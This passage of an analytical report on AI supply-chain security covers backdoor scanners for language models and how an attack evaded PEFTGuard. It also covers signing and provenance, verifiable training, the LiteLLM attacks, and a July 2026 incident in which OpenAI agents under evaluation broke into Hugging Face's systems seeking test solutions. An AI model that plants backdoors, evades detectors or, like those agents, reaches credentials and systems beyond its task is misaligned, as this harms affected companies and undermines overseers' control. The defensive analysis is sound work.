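Finally, the scanner checks whether any of the ten best candidates really changes the model's behaviour.

The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They made 45 of these themselves, using tasks from *Sleeper Agents*. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models trained to give a fixed reply and five of the six trained to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

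These are good results for a method that isn't given the trigger, but it still needs some idea of what the backdoor does. The last step used one measure to recognise fixed replies and another to recognise insecure code, so a different kind of attack might need a new measure. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same reply, and that it should not be treated as a "silver bullet".

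Memorisation may also be weaker with other backdoors. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this part of the method on a model whose trigger was an obsessive tone about a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor. The texts were short and the test did not run the whole scanner, but the result suggests that triggers based on meaning are much harder to extract than fixed strings. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* used a different technique, which recovered such triggers from toy models but failed in more realistic settings.

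BAIT, the scanner that won TrojAI's language model rounds, looks for the text the attacker wants the model to produce instead of the trigger. A model trained to produce a fixed sentence tends to complete that sentence once it has the first word. BAIT therefore tries every token in the vocabulary as a first word and checks whether the model continues with unusual confidence. It needs the probabilities of the model's output tokens but not its weights. It had a ROC-AUC of 1.00 in the contest, where the organisers kept the test models secret, and 0.98 on a wider set of 125 models.

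BAIT did less well when Bullwinkel and colleagues tried it on their own models. It detected between 43% and 92% of the backdoored models in three families and failed to finish within 24 hours on a fourth. They were comparing it with their own scanner, so they had an interest in the result, but a drop of this size is common when a detector is run on models unlike those its developers used. BAIT also cannot work if the output the attacker wants varies with the question. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a trigger that makes a model obey any harmful request.

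Other detectors cover narrower cases. *EntropyScan* (2026) examines models that take both images and text. While a model with a downloaded adapter is running, *LoRAScan* (2026) checks each prompt and rejects those that seem to contain a trigger.

| Method | Access needed | Tested on | Backdoors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Model files | 47 backdoored language models, 13 clean | 36 of 41 with fixed replies, 5 of 6 with insecure code | 0 of 13 |
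| BAIT | Output probabilities | 125 language models, about half backdoored | ROC-AUC of 0.98 | Included in the ROC-AUC |
| *EntropyScan* | The model's internal attention | 96 backdoored image-and-text models, 96 clean | 97.3% | 0 of 96 |
| *LoRAScan* | The adapter and each prompt | 12,475 prompts with triggers, 12,475 without | 98.5% of prompts | 3.4% of prompts |

None of these rates was measured against attacks designed to evade the method being tested. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger, but did not test this. Such an attack would not require a new technique, since some of the models in the BAIT tests had already been trained to respond only when two separate phrases appeared together.

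Attackers can change their methods to evade a detector. PEFTGuard looks for unusual patterns in the weights of adapters, but according to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a later attack blended the backdoor into an adapter's weights so that PEFTGuard could no longer separate it from normal variation.

### False alarms when backdoors are rare

Clean models also contain things that look like backdoors. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a model that answers in Spanish after the words "Respond Spanish:", which technically work like a trigger but are harmless. Microsoft's scanner recovered triggers without being given them in advance, so the post goes too far in concluding that defenders can't find a good backdoor unless they know what the attacker wants, but its warning about false alarms is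 sound. TrojAI's researchers found "natural" trojans, weaknesses that models develop by learning misleading shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. In an early test on three backdoored and five clean models, the scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) labelled clean models "suspicious" because they reacted oddly to rare tokens.

Even a low false alarm rate causes trouble when nearly all models are clean. According to Faisal, the Malspark scan of Hugging Face covered 226,310 GGUF repositories and found five malicious ones. (Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* counted 156,838 GGUF models in January 2026, so the collection is growing quickly.) Those five had malicious templates, not backdoored weights. Nobody knows how many models have backdoored weights, but five can serve as an illustrative figure.

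Suppose a scanner catches all five and wrongly flags 0.1% of the 226,305 clean repositories. It raises about 226 false alarms and five real ones, so only one alert in 46 is real. The result depends heavily on the false alarm rate:

| Clean models wrongly flagged | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,263 | 1 in 454 |
| 0.1% | 226 | 1 in 46 |
| 0.01% | 23 | About 1 in 6 |
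| 0.001% | 2 | About 2 in 3 |

Published tests are far too small to show which row applies. A scanner that raises no false alarms on 13 clean models could still have a false-alarm rate as high as about 20%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, researchers would need to test about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm.

Scanning can still be useful. A registry with enough staff could investigate 231 alerts. If the scanner has reconstructed a trigger, an investigator can test whether it makes the model do something harmful, which would quickly rule out many false alarms. Scanning is also more informative when there is already reason to suspect a model. If one in 100 models from a doubtful source had a backdoor, and a scanner caught 88% of them and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest, about nine in ten of its alerts would be correct.

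### No backdoor found

A trigger that reliably produces harmful behaviour proves that a model has a backdoor, and anyone with a copy of the model can repeat the test. There is no equivalent proof that a model is clean. When a scanner finds nothing, the model may have no backdoor, or it may have one whose trigger was not among the scanner's candidates. Microsoft's scanner missed some backdoors for this reason, and its results for those models looked the same as for clean ones.

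Better scanners will miss fewer backdoors. A clean result from a scanner with a high detection rate is evidence that a model has no backdoor of the kinds the scanner was tested on, but an attacker can use another kind.

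## What signatures, provenance records and other software defences prove about a model

No test can show that a model is free of backdoors, so a company that downloads a model has to rely partly on knowing who published it and how they made it. Software developers already have tools for checking this, such as signatures and provenance records. These tools also work on model files, but several of them prove much less about a model than about a program.

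### Signatures

A developer signs a file by signing its hash with a private key, so a valid signature shows that the key's holder approved exactly this file. Checking the signature stops an attacker who alters a download on its way to the user, or who can upload files but can't sign them.

A thief who copies a private key can use it until somebody notices, so many projects now use Sigstore, an open-source system that does without stored keys. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* explains how it works:

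1. The developer or release pipeline proves its identity, for example as a particular GitHub workflow.
2. Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that ties this identity to a new key and expires after about ten minutes.
3. The signer signs the file and throws the key away.
4. A timestamp or an entry in a public log shows that the signing happened before the certificate expired.

On 22 November 2026 Chainguard, which sells hardened software components, reported a flaw in this scheme. Sigstore accepted a public key that makes one signature valid for every file. In Ed25519, a common signature method, a signature consists of a point R on a curve and a number s, and it is valid if

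s × B = R + k × A

Here B is a fixed point, A is the public key, and k is a number computed from R, A and the file. The file affects the equation only through k. If A is the curve's identity point, which behaves like zero, then k × A is zero and the file no longer affects the equation. The timestamp covers the signature and not the file, so an old timestamp also remained valid. An attacker who stole one login token could therefore sign new files indefinitely. Sigstore's maintainers fixed the flaw the same day.

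The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, publishes a specification for signing models. The signer lists the hash of every file in the model's folder and signs the list, so altering the chat template invalidates the signature, as altering the weights does. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) notes that the specification works with Sigstore, stored keys or certificate chains, and that NVIDIA signs every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue. On Hugging Face, by contrast, provenance data is widely incomplete and rarely signed, according to a study cited by Cesarano and Monperrus. Few users would notice a missing signature, since Nguyen and colleagues found no sign of developers checking where a model came from.

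A signature on a model, like one on a program, proves who approved these exact bytes. It does not protect users when the publisher is the attacker or when an attacker controls the publisher's release pipeline. LiteLLM switched to keyless signing on 15 November, which removes a key that attackers could steal. Keyless signing would not have stopped the October attack, because the company's own pipeline signed the malware.

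Models pose a further problem because people often change them after release. Quantizing a model creates a new file with a new hash, so the developer's signature no longer applies. Someone who runs a volunteer's GGUF copy has, at best, the volunteer's signature. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) adds that fine-tuning only some of the weights still requires measuring and signing the whole model again. Current systems also cannot attest to a base model and its adapter together while letting users check each part efficiently.

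### Build provenance

A build provenance record identifies the system that produced a file and the inputs it used. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a Linux Foundation framework, grades how hard such a record is to fake.

| SLSA build level | Requirement | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing |
| 1 | A provenance record exists | Mistakes, such as building from the wrong version |
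| 2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the record | Changes to the file or record after the build |
| 3 | The service isolates builds from each other and keeps its signing keys away from them | One build tampering with another, or forging its own record |

SLSA describes a single build, while in-toto, a related framework, covers a sequence of steps. The project's owner signs a plan that lists the steps and who may carry out each one. Whoever carries out a step signs the hashes of its input and output files. A user can then check that the output of each step matches the input of the next, which exposes any file replaced between steps.

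A model developer can use both. A record might state which cluster produced the weights, which script it ran, and the hash of the dataset it used. That would catch an attacker who replaces the weights between training and publication, but not one who controls the cluster, because the cluster would sign a truthful-looking record for a backdoored model. Cesarano and Monperrus write that the trust "shifts from the artifact to the attestor", which here is the cluster.

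They cite LiteLLM's pipeline as one that issued valid signatures for malicious code. But they were writing about the March attack, in which LiteLLM says the attackers bypassed the pipeline. The October attack fits their description much better.

### Why two training runs give different weights

An attacker who controls a build system can also corrupt a program, but reproducible builds make this detectable. If a build is reproducible, the same source code and tools always produce the same file, bit for bit. An independent party can therefore rebuild the program and compare hashes, and a mismatch reveals tampering. Making builds reproducible takes some work because they often include details such as the current time, but the Linux distribution Debian can now rebuild well over 90% of its packages identically.

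Repeating a training run does not normally produce an identical model, mainly because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer that keeps three significant digits adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds them from left to right, 100.4 rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, the total is 100.8, which rounds to 101. A graphics processor splits a long sum among thousands of parallel workers, and the order in which it combines their results can vary between runs. Each difference is tiny, but training repeats such sums over millions of steps, each starting from the result of the last, so the differences can build up. Different drivers, processors or software versions can also change the rounding.

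Pham and colleagues (2020), in a study that Cesarano and Monperrus cite, found that the accuracy of otherwise identical training runs could differ by up to 2.9 percentage points for these reasons alone.

An auditor who repeats an honest training run will therefore get a different hash, just as if somebody had tampered with the original:

P(hashes differ | honest run) ≈ P(hashes differ | tampered run) ≈ 1

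The mismatch is equally likely in both cases, so it is not evidence for either. A user can still use the hash to confirm that a copy has the same weights as the developer's, but not to find out how the developer made them.

This is partly a choice, although Cesarano and Monperrus treat it as unavoidable. Developers can force a fixed order of operations on identical machines, which slows training somewhat. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) got identical weights from different types of graphics processor. The trainer computed at higher precision than necessary, rounded the results, and recorded how it had rounded borderline cases so that the auditor could do the same. Their largest model had 117 million parameters, and the auditor had to repeat the training, which for a frontier model would cost about as much as the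 original run.

Even if an auditor repeated the training run exactly, they would not discover poisoned data, because the same data would produce the same backdoor. They would only learn that the developer had followed the stated procedure.

### Substitutes for rebuilding a model

Cesarano and Monperrus think the most practical approach is to verify training separately from the other steps in the pipeline. Training is hard to repeat exactly, but preparing the data, converting a file and quantizing a model can give the same output every time. Auditors can check those steps by comparing hashes and use the more difficult methods only for training.

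Users could already check quantized models by repeating the quantization. A company that doubts a volunteer's GGUF file can download the developer's signed weights, quantize them with the same tool and settings, and compare the results. If the volunteer didn't record the settings, the company can use the copy it quantized itself. The same check works for merged models, which people make by averaging the weights of several models without further training. It takes little computation, but it doesn't verify the training step.

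An auditor can check training by repeating parts of it and allowing for small differences. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia and colleagues (2021) have the trainer save the weights at regular intervals and record the order of the data. The auditor repeats the training for some of these intervals, starting from the saved weights, and accepts the result if it is close enough to the next saved version. They tested this on small image classifiers. For large models, storage alone would be a burden. The weights of a model with 8 billion parameters take up about 16 gigabytes at the usual precision, so a thousand saved versions would need about 16 terabytes.

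An auditor who repeats only part of the training may also miss the part that matters. If an attacker tampered with m intervals and the auditor repeats a randomly chosen fraction f of the run, the chance of including at least one of them is about

1 − (1 − f)^m

If ten intervals were tampered with, an auditor who repeats 5% of the training has about a 40% chance of including at least one of them, and would have to repeat about 26% for a 95% chance. Even then, the auditor will detect the tampering only if it moved the weights further than the auditor's tolerance. Later researchers found ways to forge records that pass this kind of check, mostly by exploiting that tolerance.

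With cryptographic proofs of training, a verifier doesn't have to repeat training steps or accept results within a tolerance. The trainer commits to a dataset and produces a mathematical proof that every step was computed correctly from it, which anyone can check without seeing the data. Producing the proof is slow. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh et al., 2024) reports 15 minutes of proving time per training step for an image model with 10 million parameters, although checking the finished proof took only 130 milliseconds. At that rate, 100,000 steps would take almost three years, for a network 800 times smaller than an 8-billion-parameter language model. Other systems have reduced the time per step, but on similarly small networks.

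Hardware attestation adds much less overhead. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. They can also sign a statement of which code they loaded, using a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. Vaswani and colleagues (2023) added this to an AI processor and, in tests on a development board, found that it slowed training by less than 5%. NVIDIA sells graphics processors with a similar feature.

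The user then has to trust the manufacturer and whoever has physical access to the machine. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device attached to a server's memory to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD systems, including attestation keys on Intel systems. The device costs less than $1,000. The attack could also undermine the attestation of NVIDIA's processors. A dishonest developer has prolonged physical access to its own servers, so this weakness matters more for proving a developer's honesty than for keeping out remote intruders.

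| Method | Main cost | Published demonstration | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the pipeline | Repeating the cheap steps | None given by Cesarano and Monperrus | The training step |
| Exact repetition | Another full training run | 117 million parameters | Poisoned data |
| Approximate repetition | Part of the run, plus storage | Small image classifiers | Small changes, unchecked intervals, poisoned data |
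| Cryptographic proof | 15 minutes per step in the 2024 system | 10 million parameters | Poisoned data |
| Hardware attestation | Under 5% in speed | Standard training tasks on a development board | Physical attacks, the chip's maker, poisoned data |

Cesarano and Monperrus judge that neither approximate repetition nor hardware attestation yet exists at the scale of frontier training. Hardware attestation seems the most likely to reach that scale, because it adds little overhead and the chips are on sale. But it can only show that a particular program ran on particular data.

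### Bills of materials and traceability

A bill of materials lets a company find out quickly whether it is running a component that has turned out to be malicious. After the October attack, a company with accurate lists could have searched them for LiteLLM 1.107.0 instead of checking every server. The two main formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP. CycloneDX added fields for machine learning in 2023, and SPDX added profiles for AI models and datasets in 2024. These additions cover details such as a model's design, training data and known limitations, and how the data was collected.

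Other people can often check a program's list of components, because a scanner can open the package and find libraries that the developer forgot to mention. No comparable method can recover the full list of training datasets from a model's weights, so users have to rely on the developer's list, and an attacker can leave a dataset out of it. Even a complete list may not help, because a correctly named dataset can contain a poisoned web page.

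Cesarano and Monperrus also criticise AI bills of materials for describing each artifact without linking it to the others. They call this the traceability gap, meaning that nobody can list everything that went into a model or everything made from it. Their example is LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion captioned images. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse in the dataset and recommended withdrawing the models trained on it where feasible. No software linked the dataset to those models, so nobody could list them all.

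Model registries record some of this history, but they depend largely on what people choose to enter. When Nguyen and colleagues counted 419 models fine-tuned from flagged ones, they relied on a tag naming the base model, so they would have missed any model whose publisher omitted the tag. Linking models to code was even harder because there was no standard way to connect a model to its GitHub project. For their study of developers' discussions, Nguyen and colleagues started with 687,653 Hugging Face models that had at least one download and one like. They searched the descriptions for web addresses and found only 8,972 distinct pairs of linked projects.

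A model's ancestry is also more complicated than a program's. A distilled model descends from both a teacher and a dataset, and a merged model has several parents. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that SLSA and in-toto can't represent this because they assume a single parent and a repeatable process, but in-toto records can list any number of input files. The bigger obstacle is that companies have reasons not to disclose the inputs, such as data licences, trade secrets and the risk of being sued. The researchers suggest signed statements that reveal only one property, such as that a model was not trained on a certain dataset, and expect some disclosures to need "regulatory or contractual pressure".

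### Vulnerability identifiers and patches

A flaw found in a program usually gets a public identifier, most often a CVE number. Scanners match the number against a company's bill of materials, and the company installs a patch. The system also works for malicious packages. Schaumann (2026), in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*, forwarded an advisory for the March release to a security mailing list about 28 hours after the first malicious upload, and the advisory already had identifiers in two databases.

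Flaws in the software around a model fit easily into the CVE system. For example, an outdated library exposed projects to CVE-2024-34359, an injection flaw in a package for running GGUF models. But most of the problems that AI developers discuss never get a CVE number. Nguyen and colleagues used a classifier to find 312,868 security discussions about AI projects on Hugging Face and GitHub, only 320 of which were linked to a CVE. They counted discussions of crashes and incompatible files, and most of those problems would not qualify for a CVE, so the real gap is smaller than these figures suggest.

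Their count of solutions is more informative. They read a sample of 753 discussions and recorded each type of problem and solution developers mentioned.

| Where the problem or solution lies | Problems | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| System and software | 945 | 369 |
| External tools and dependencies | 339 | 289 |
| Model | 164 | 33 |
| Data | 77 | 6 |

The two columns do not match exactly, because a change in one area can solve a problem in another. Even so, developers rarely had a remedy for problems in the model or the data, and the few they mentioned were mostly workarounds, such as filtering the output.

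Patching a model gives much less assurance that a flaw has gone than patching a program does. A patch to a program changes a few lines, and a reviewer can see that the faulty code has gone. To patch a model, a developer has to train it further or replace it. Further training changes weights throughout the model, can affect unrelated answers, and may leave part of a backdoor in place. Nobody can confirm from the new weights that the flaw has gone.

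Patching conventional software has become harder too, because AI agents can study a published fix and work out how to attack people who haven't installed it. LiteLLM now releases fixes for its most severe vulnerabilities to a private registry first, so organisations with access get them before everyone else, including attackers.

### Pinning, rollback and models behind an API

Pinning protects a company from malicious updates until it chooses to upgrade, and rollback lets it return to a version that worked. Both work well for a downloaded model because the company can record the hash, keep a copy, and run the same weights for years. Pinning doesn't help if the model already had a backdoor when the company downloaded it.

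A whole AI system is harder to pin. Package managers record which versions of two packages work together, but nothing comparable exists for the connections between a model and the parts around it. Cesarano and Monperrus call this the versioning gap. The company chatbot, for example, searches the staff handbook with an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers so that a program can compare meanings. If an engineer updates the embedding model without rebuilding the index of the handbook, the search compares numbers from two different models and returns the wrong passages without showing an error.

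A package manager uses a lockfile to record the exact version of everything it installed. The researchers propose an equivalent that would pin the model, adapter, index, prompt template and filters together and state which depend on each other, so that software could refuse an incompatible combination.

A lockfile can't pin a model behind an API, because the customer has no copy of the weights. Some providers offer dated versions of their models, which helps with planned changes. But the customer can't compute a hash to check that a version's weights haven't changed, and once the provider retires a version, nobody else can restore it. Rollback then depends on the cooperation of a provider that may itself be compromised.

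Customers can still test a model's answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared answers from commercial APIs that offered Meta's open-weight Llama models with answers from the original weights. At 11 of 31 services, the answers had a different statistical distribution. Quantization or different settings could explain this without malice. The test requires a trusted copy of the model, which customers of a closed model don't have. It would also miss a backdoor that leaves ordinary answers unchanged.

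Cesarano and Monperrus suggest contracts in which the provider agrees to version guarantees and publishes a cryptographic commitment to each model it serves. The commitment would stop a provider from later denying that it had switched models. The customer would still need proof that the committed model had produced the answers, most plausibly from hardware attestation on the provider's servers.

### Failures that raise no error

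Cesarano and Monperrus also name a gap in observability, the ability to notice that a system's behaviour has changed and trace the change to its cause. Conventional software often crashes or shows an error message when it fails, but an AI system tends to keep producing plausible answers. Suppose the chatbot gets worse in the same fortnight that engineers rebuilt the handbook index, tightened a filter and edited the system prompt. The usual dashboards measure speed and error rates, which would look normal, and nobody could tell which change was responsible.

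Something similar happened by accident with LiteLLM's gateway in July 2026. For some customers who used Claude through Amazon's Bedrock cloud service, an update stopped Bedrock from reusing text it had already processed. LiteLLM reported that every request still returned a correct answer, but some teams' daily costs doubled or tripled. The fault lasted six days and showed up only in higher bills and a lower rate of reuse.

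To close the gap, the researchers want serving software to label every answer with the versions of the model, prompt, index and filters that produced it. Monitoring software would then check for shifts in measures such as answer length or refusal rate. This would make ordinary faults much easier to trace, but it would help less against a backdoor that only one attacker uses, because a few altered answers would not shift the averages.

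Attackers' mistakes often expose malicious code. The malicious version of LiteLLM released in March, for instance, used up the memory on a developer's computer. A backdoor in a model's weights is less likely to be exposed this way, because it needs no extra program, file or network connection, and the model performs the same operations for each token whether or not the trigger is present.

### Testing the defences on three attacks

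In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, intruders planted a program in the company's build system. According to an analysis by the security company CrowdStrike, the program waited until the server began to compile SolarWinds' Orion product, replaced one source file with an altered copy, then restored the original. SolarWinds signed the result, and as many as 18,000 customers installed it. Reading the stored source code would not have revealed the change. A second build on a clean machine would have produced a different file, and SolarWinds later began to build its software in several separate environments and compare the results.

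The attacker who put a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool used in most Linux systems, was a trusted maintainer. Somebody calling themselves Jia Tan contributed useful work for about two years and gained the right to publish releases. In February and March 2024, they released two versions with a backdoor that let the holder of a secret key run commands on certain servers. Most of the malicious code was in the public repository, disguised as test data, but the script that activated it was only in the release archive. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor after noticing that remote logins took about half a second longer than usual.

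LiteLLM had far more protection in October 2026 than either of these projects. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (Park, 2026), a summary on the Korean PyTorch users' forum, lists a separate release repository, signed container images, and Trusted Publishing, which lets PyPI accept uploads from a named workflow instead of a stored token. The malicious version passed through all of them, but Singh showed that it didn't match the public source. He compared the hash of every file in the source archive with LiteLLM's repository and found five edited files. Four had an edit that also appears in legitimate releases. The fifth had one extra line that told the build tool to include the attacker's folder.

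The table shows how each defence would have done if the users or the developer had applied it fully.

| Defence | SolarWinds | XZ Utils | LiteLLM, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Valid | Valid, from the attacker | Valid |
| Build provenance | Accurate record of a corrupted server | Would have shown that no hosted service made the archive | Would have shown the malicious repository only if it listed every input |
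| Rebuild from the stored source | Mismatch | Mismatch, if built from the repository and not the archive | Mismatch |
| Bill of materials | Finds affected systems afterwards | Finds affected systems afterwards | Finds affected systems afterwards |
| Pinning to an earlier version | Safe until the upgrade | Safe until the upgrade | Safe until the upgrade |

Comparison with the source is the only defence in the table that would have exposed all three attacks before anyone ran the software. Jia Tan could have evaded it, though, by putting the activating script in the repository and hoping that nobody would read it closely.

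The SolarWinds attack would be harder to catch if the target were a model. An intruder on a training cluster could add poisoned documents during the run and remove them afterwards. Repeating the run wouldn't expose the tampering, because the weights would come out different anyway. An insider like Jia Tan would have an even easier time, because a model has no readable source to compare the weights with. But an attack like the one on LiteLLM, in which somebody takes over a developer's release pipeline and publishes altered weights, would be no harder to catch than it is with a program. The developer could compare the published file's hash with one recorded at the end of training, which works provided the attacker can't also change the recorded hash.

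### Where AI is worse off, no worse off and better off

Defences that depend on reading or repeating something work less well for AI models than for ordinary software. Reviewers can't read a change to the weights, auditors can't usefully repeat the training, and users can't check a list of training data against the finished model. Customers who use a model through an API are in the weakest position, because they also can't hold it to a specific version. Signatures and records of who published a file work equally well for models and ordinary programs, and fail in the same way when an attacker takes over the publisher.

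An operator can check model weights more carefully than software packages, because there are few of them and they seldom change. The reference stack of Cesarano and Monperrus contains 11,508 packages. If each had two new versions a year, an operator would face about 63 updates a day, too many for any company to examine. The same operator might replace its main model only once or twice a year. It could spend a week on each replacement, checking the signature, running a scan, quantizing the weights itself and getting approval from two people. It would also be under less pressure to install new weights quickly, because weights in a safe format don't develop flaws that let an attacker take over the server.

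Altered weights are also a little harder to slip into a release unnoticed because of their size. A full set runs to many gigabytes, while the three files that the attacker added to LiteLLM in October came to less than 48 kilobytes. Weights in a safe format can act only through the model's output, so a company can limit the damage by restricting which tools the model may use. A malicious package, by contrast, has the full access of whoever installed it as soon as it runs.

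These advantages apply mainly to original models from well-known developers. They apply less to adapters, which are small, to quantized copies, which volunteers publish in the hundreds of thousands, and to models behind an API, which providers can change at any time.

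## What a large-scale compromise would look like

Four quantities determine how much damage a compromise can do:

- how many systems install the component
- how long the compromise stays undetected
- what the component has permission to do on those systems
- how hard the damage is to undo

A compromise can be large by one measure and small by another. PyPI removed LiteLLM's malicious March release within hours, but build servers and developers had already downloaded it many thousands of times. The SolarWinds compromise affected at most 18,000 customers, but the altered updates went unnoticed for almost nine months. The intruders went further into only about 100 companies and nine US federal agencies, some of which needed months to be sure the intruders had gone.

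### How many people downloaded the malicious LiteLLM releases

The first two quantities are easiest to estimate for LiteLLM, because several people published download figures. Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys* reports 3,408,615 downloads of the package on a single day in March. LiteLLM said the March versions were available for 40 minutes. At 3.4 million downloads a day, or about 2,360 a minute, that would mean about 94,000 downloads. Cornelißen says the October version was on PyPI for 104 minutes, which would mean about 246,000 at the same rate.

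The figure of 3.6 million downloads a day, used in the title of McCarty and Aguirre's *PyPI package with 3.6m daily downloads is compromised*, is probably a little high for this purpose. Trend Micro also reports 95 million downloads over a month, or about 3.2 million a day. PyPI puts the usual number at 15 to 20 million a week, or 2.1 to 2.9 million a day.

A bigger problem is that the calculation assumes everybody received the newest version. PyPI counted just over 119,000 downloads of the two malicious March versions in the 2 hours 32 minutes before it quarantined them. The package's normal rate of about 1,700 installs a minute would have produced about 258,000. PyPI concludes that only 40 to 50% of installations were unpinned. *25th March 2026* (2026), on Simon Willison's blog, reports a separate count by Daniel Hnyk of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. The table applies each rate to both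 exposure times.

| Basis for the rate | Downloads per minute | In 40 minutes | In 104 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 million a day | 2,500 | 100,000 | 260,000 |
| 3.4 million a day | 2,360 | 94,000 | 246,000 |
| PyPI's normal rate, all versions | 1,700 | 68,000 | 177,000 |
| Hnyk's count of malicious versions | 1,020 | 41,000 | 106,000 |
| PyPI's count of malicious versions | 780 | 31,000 | 81,000 |

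The last two rows are the best guide because they count downloads of the malware itself. They suggest that the October release was downloaded between 81,000 and 106,000 times from PyPI, if about as many people were installing LiteLLM as in March. Both attacks happened midweek at a similar time of day, so their timing should make little difference to the estimate. These figures exclude the container images, which stayed up for almost an hour longer in October.

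The number of affected machines was almost certainly lower than the number of downloads. A build server may download the same package every time it tests a change, perhaps dozens of times a day, and many of those downloads go to temporary containers that last a few minutes. Mirrors and security scanners also download packages without running them. A company cache can pass one download on to hundreds of machines, but this is unlikely to offset the overcount.

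Even an exact count of infected machines could understate the harm, because the malware stole credentials that attackers can use from anywhere. A stolen publishing token can be used to compromise another package, and a stolen cloud login can give access to a whole company's systems. According to Fame Systems, the FBI warned in July that people linked to TeamPCP would probably keep using stolen credentials long after the March attack.

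In the largest published estimate, the security company CloudSEK found that the attack potentially exposed more than 2,500 organisations and about 434,000 build pipelines (Willing, 2026, *Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Companies in Largest AI Infrastructure Breach*). The pipeline count is more than three times the number of downloads of the malicious LiteLLM versions, so the package can hardly have exposed most of those pipelines. The likely explanation, from SOCRadar, is that the analysis covers five days of credential theft that began with the Trivy scanner and ended with LiteLLM. Fame Systems adds that the data show where attackers could have got in but do not prove that they did. The 434,000 figure is therefore closer to an upper limit for the whole campaign than to a count of victims.

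### The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026

An attacker who controlled a registry could compromise many packages or models at once. The closest any known intruder has come to controlling an AI registry was in July 2026, when OpenAI models undergoing a security evaluation reached Hugging Face's production systems. The models were working as agents and looking for solutions to the test.

They got in through a malicious dataset that ran code when Hugging Face processed it. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* draws on the company's forensic account, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), and on its later corrections. The agents entered production on Saturday 11 July and Hugging Face cut off their access on the Monday. In that time they reached:

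- five customer datasets that seemed related to the test
- records of searches on the dataset server
- an internal database
- several production clusters
- a small number of source code repositories
- service credentials, including one stored object that held 136 keys

The agents also gained write access to some of these systems. Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 attempts to reach stores of credentials and cluster keys.

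Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company closed the flaws in its dataset processing, rebuilt the compromised machines and revoked the affected credentials. It then began replacing other secrets as a precaution and advised users to replace their own access tokens. To find out what had happened, staff had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions. The commercial AI models they tried first refused because the logs were full of real attack commands, so staff ran an open-weight model on their own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would normally have taken days.

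Hugging Face found no sign that anybody had altered a public model, dataset or Space. By the definition used here, the event was an intrusion and not a compromise of the components people download. The company reported that its own container images and published packages were "verified clean", but it made the weaker claim of "no evidence of tampering" for the public models and datasets, which are the files most users depend on. Its finding that the agents wrote nothing to the database covers only the machines it examined. The company was also investigating itself, although outside forensic specialists helped.

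The finding is still probably correct. Hugging Face's later reports greatly extended the list of what the agents had reached but identified no altered component. The agents were looking for test answers, so they had no use for an altered component. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that every destructive command the agents sent to the cloud service was only a simulation. Outsiders can check popular models themselves by comparing the hash of a copy downloaded before July with that of the current file.

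None of this shows that Hugging Face would have stopped an attacker who wanted to alter models. That attacker would have started with some write permissions and had a weekend inside the production systems. Nobody outside the company can say whether those permissions would have been enough to change a public model.

### A few models account for most downloads

Many people and companies depend on a single registry, Hugging Face. *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) reports that it has more than 18 million users, 3 million models and 500,000 datasets, and that over 200,000 companies use it.

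*The AI Community Building the Future?* (Osborne, Ding and Kirk, 2024) studied 348,181 models on Hugging Face and found that over 70% had no downloads, while 1% accounted for 99% of all downloads. The registry has since grown almost ninefold, to about 3 million models. If the same proportions still hold, about 30,000 models receive nearly all the downloads. An attacker could therefore reach a great many people by altering an established model, whereas a newly uploaded malicious model will usually reach almost nobody. The concentration also makes the registry easier to defend, because 30,000 models are far easier to monitor than 3 million.

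NVIDIA, which makes most of the processors used for AI, announced on 3 September 2026 that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main model registry, for $12.93 billion. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, promises to keep the registry open to every model builder and not to require NVIDIA hardware. The purchase would make one company responsible for both the registry and the hardware that many users rely on for attestation, so customers who distrust NVIDIA would have fewer independent checks. It would not make downloads more concentrated, and it could fund better security, since Huang also promises to strengthen the registry's infrastructure.

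### Three ways it could happen

A large-scale compromise could take several forms, including a worm in AI packages, an altered base model, and tampering with a major developer's training. The table distinguishes steps that have happened, steps that researchers have shown in the laboratory, and steps that are conjecture.

| Step | Worm in AI packages | Altered base model | Tampering with training |
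|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Happened | Happened to packages; conjecture for a popular model's weights | Laboratory for planted text; conjecture for an intruder |
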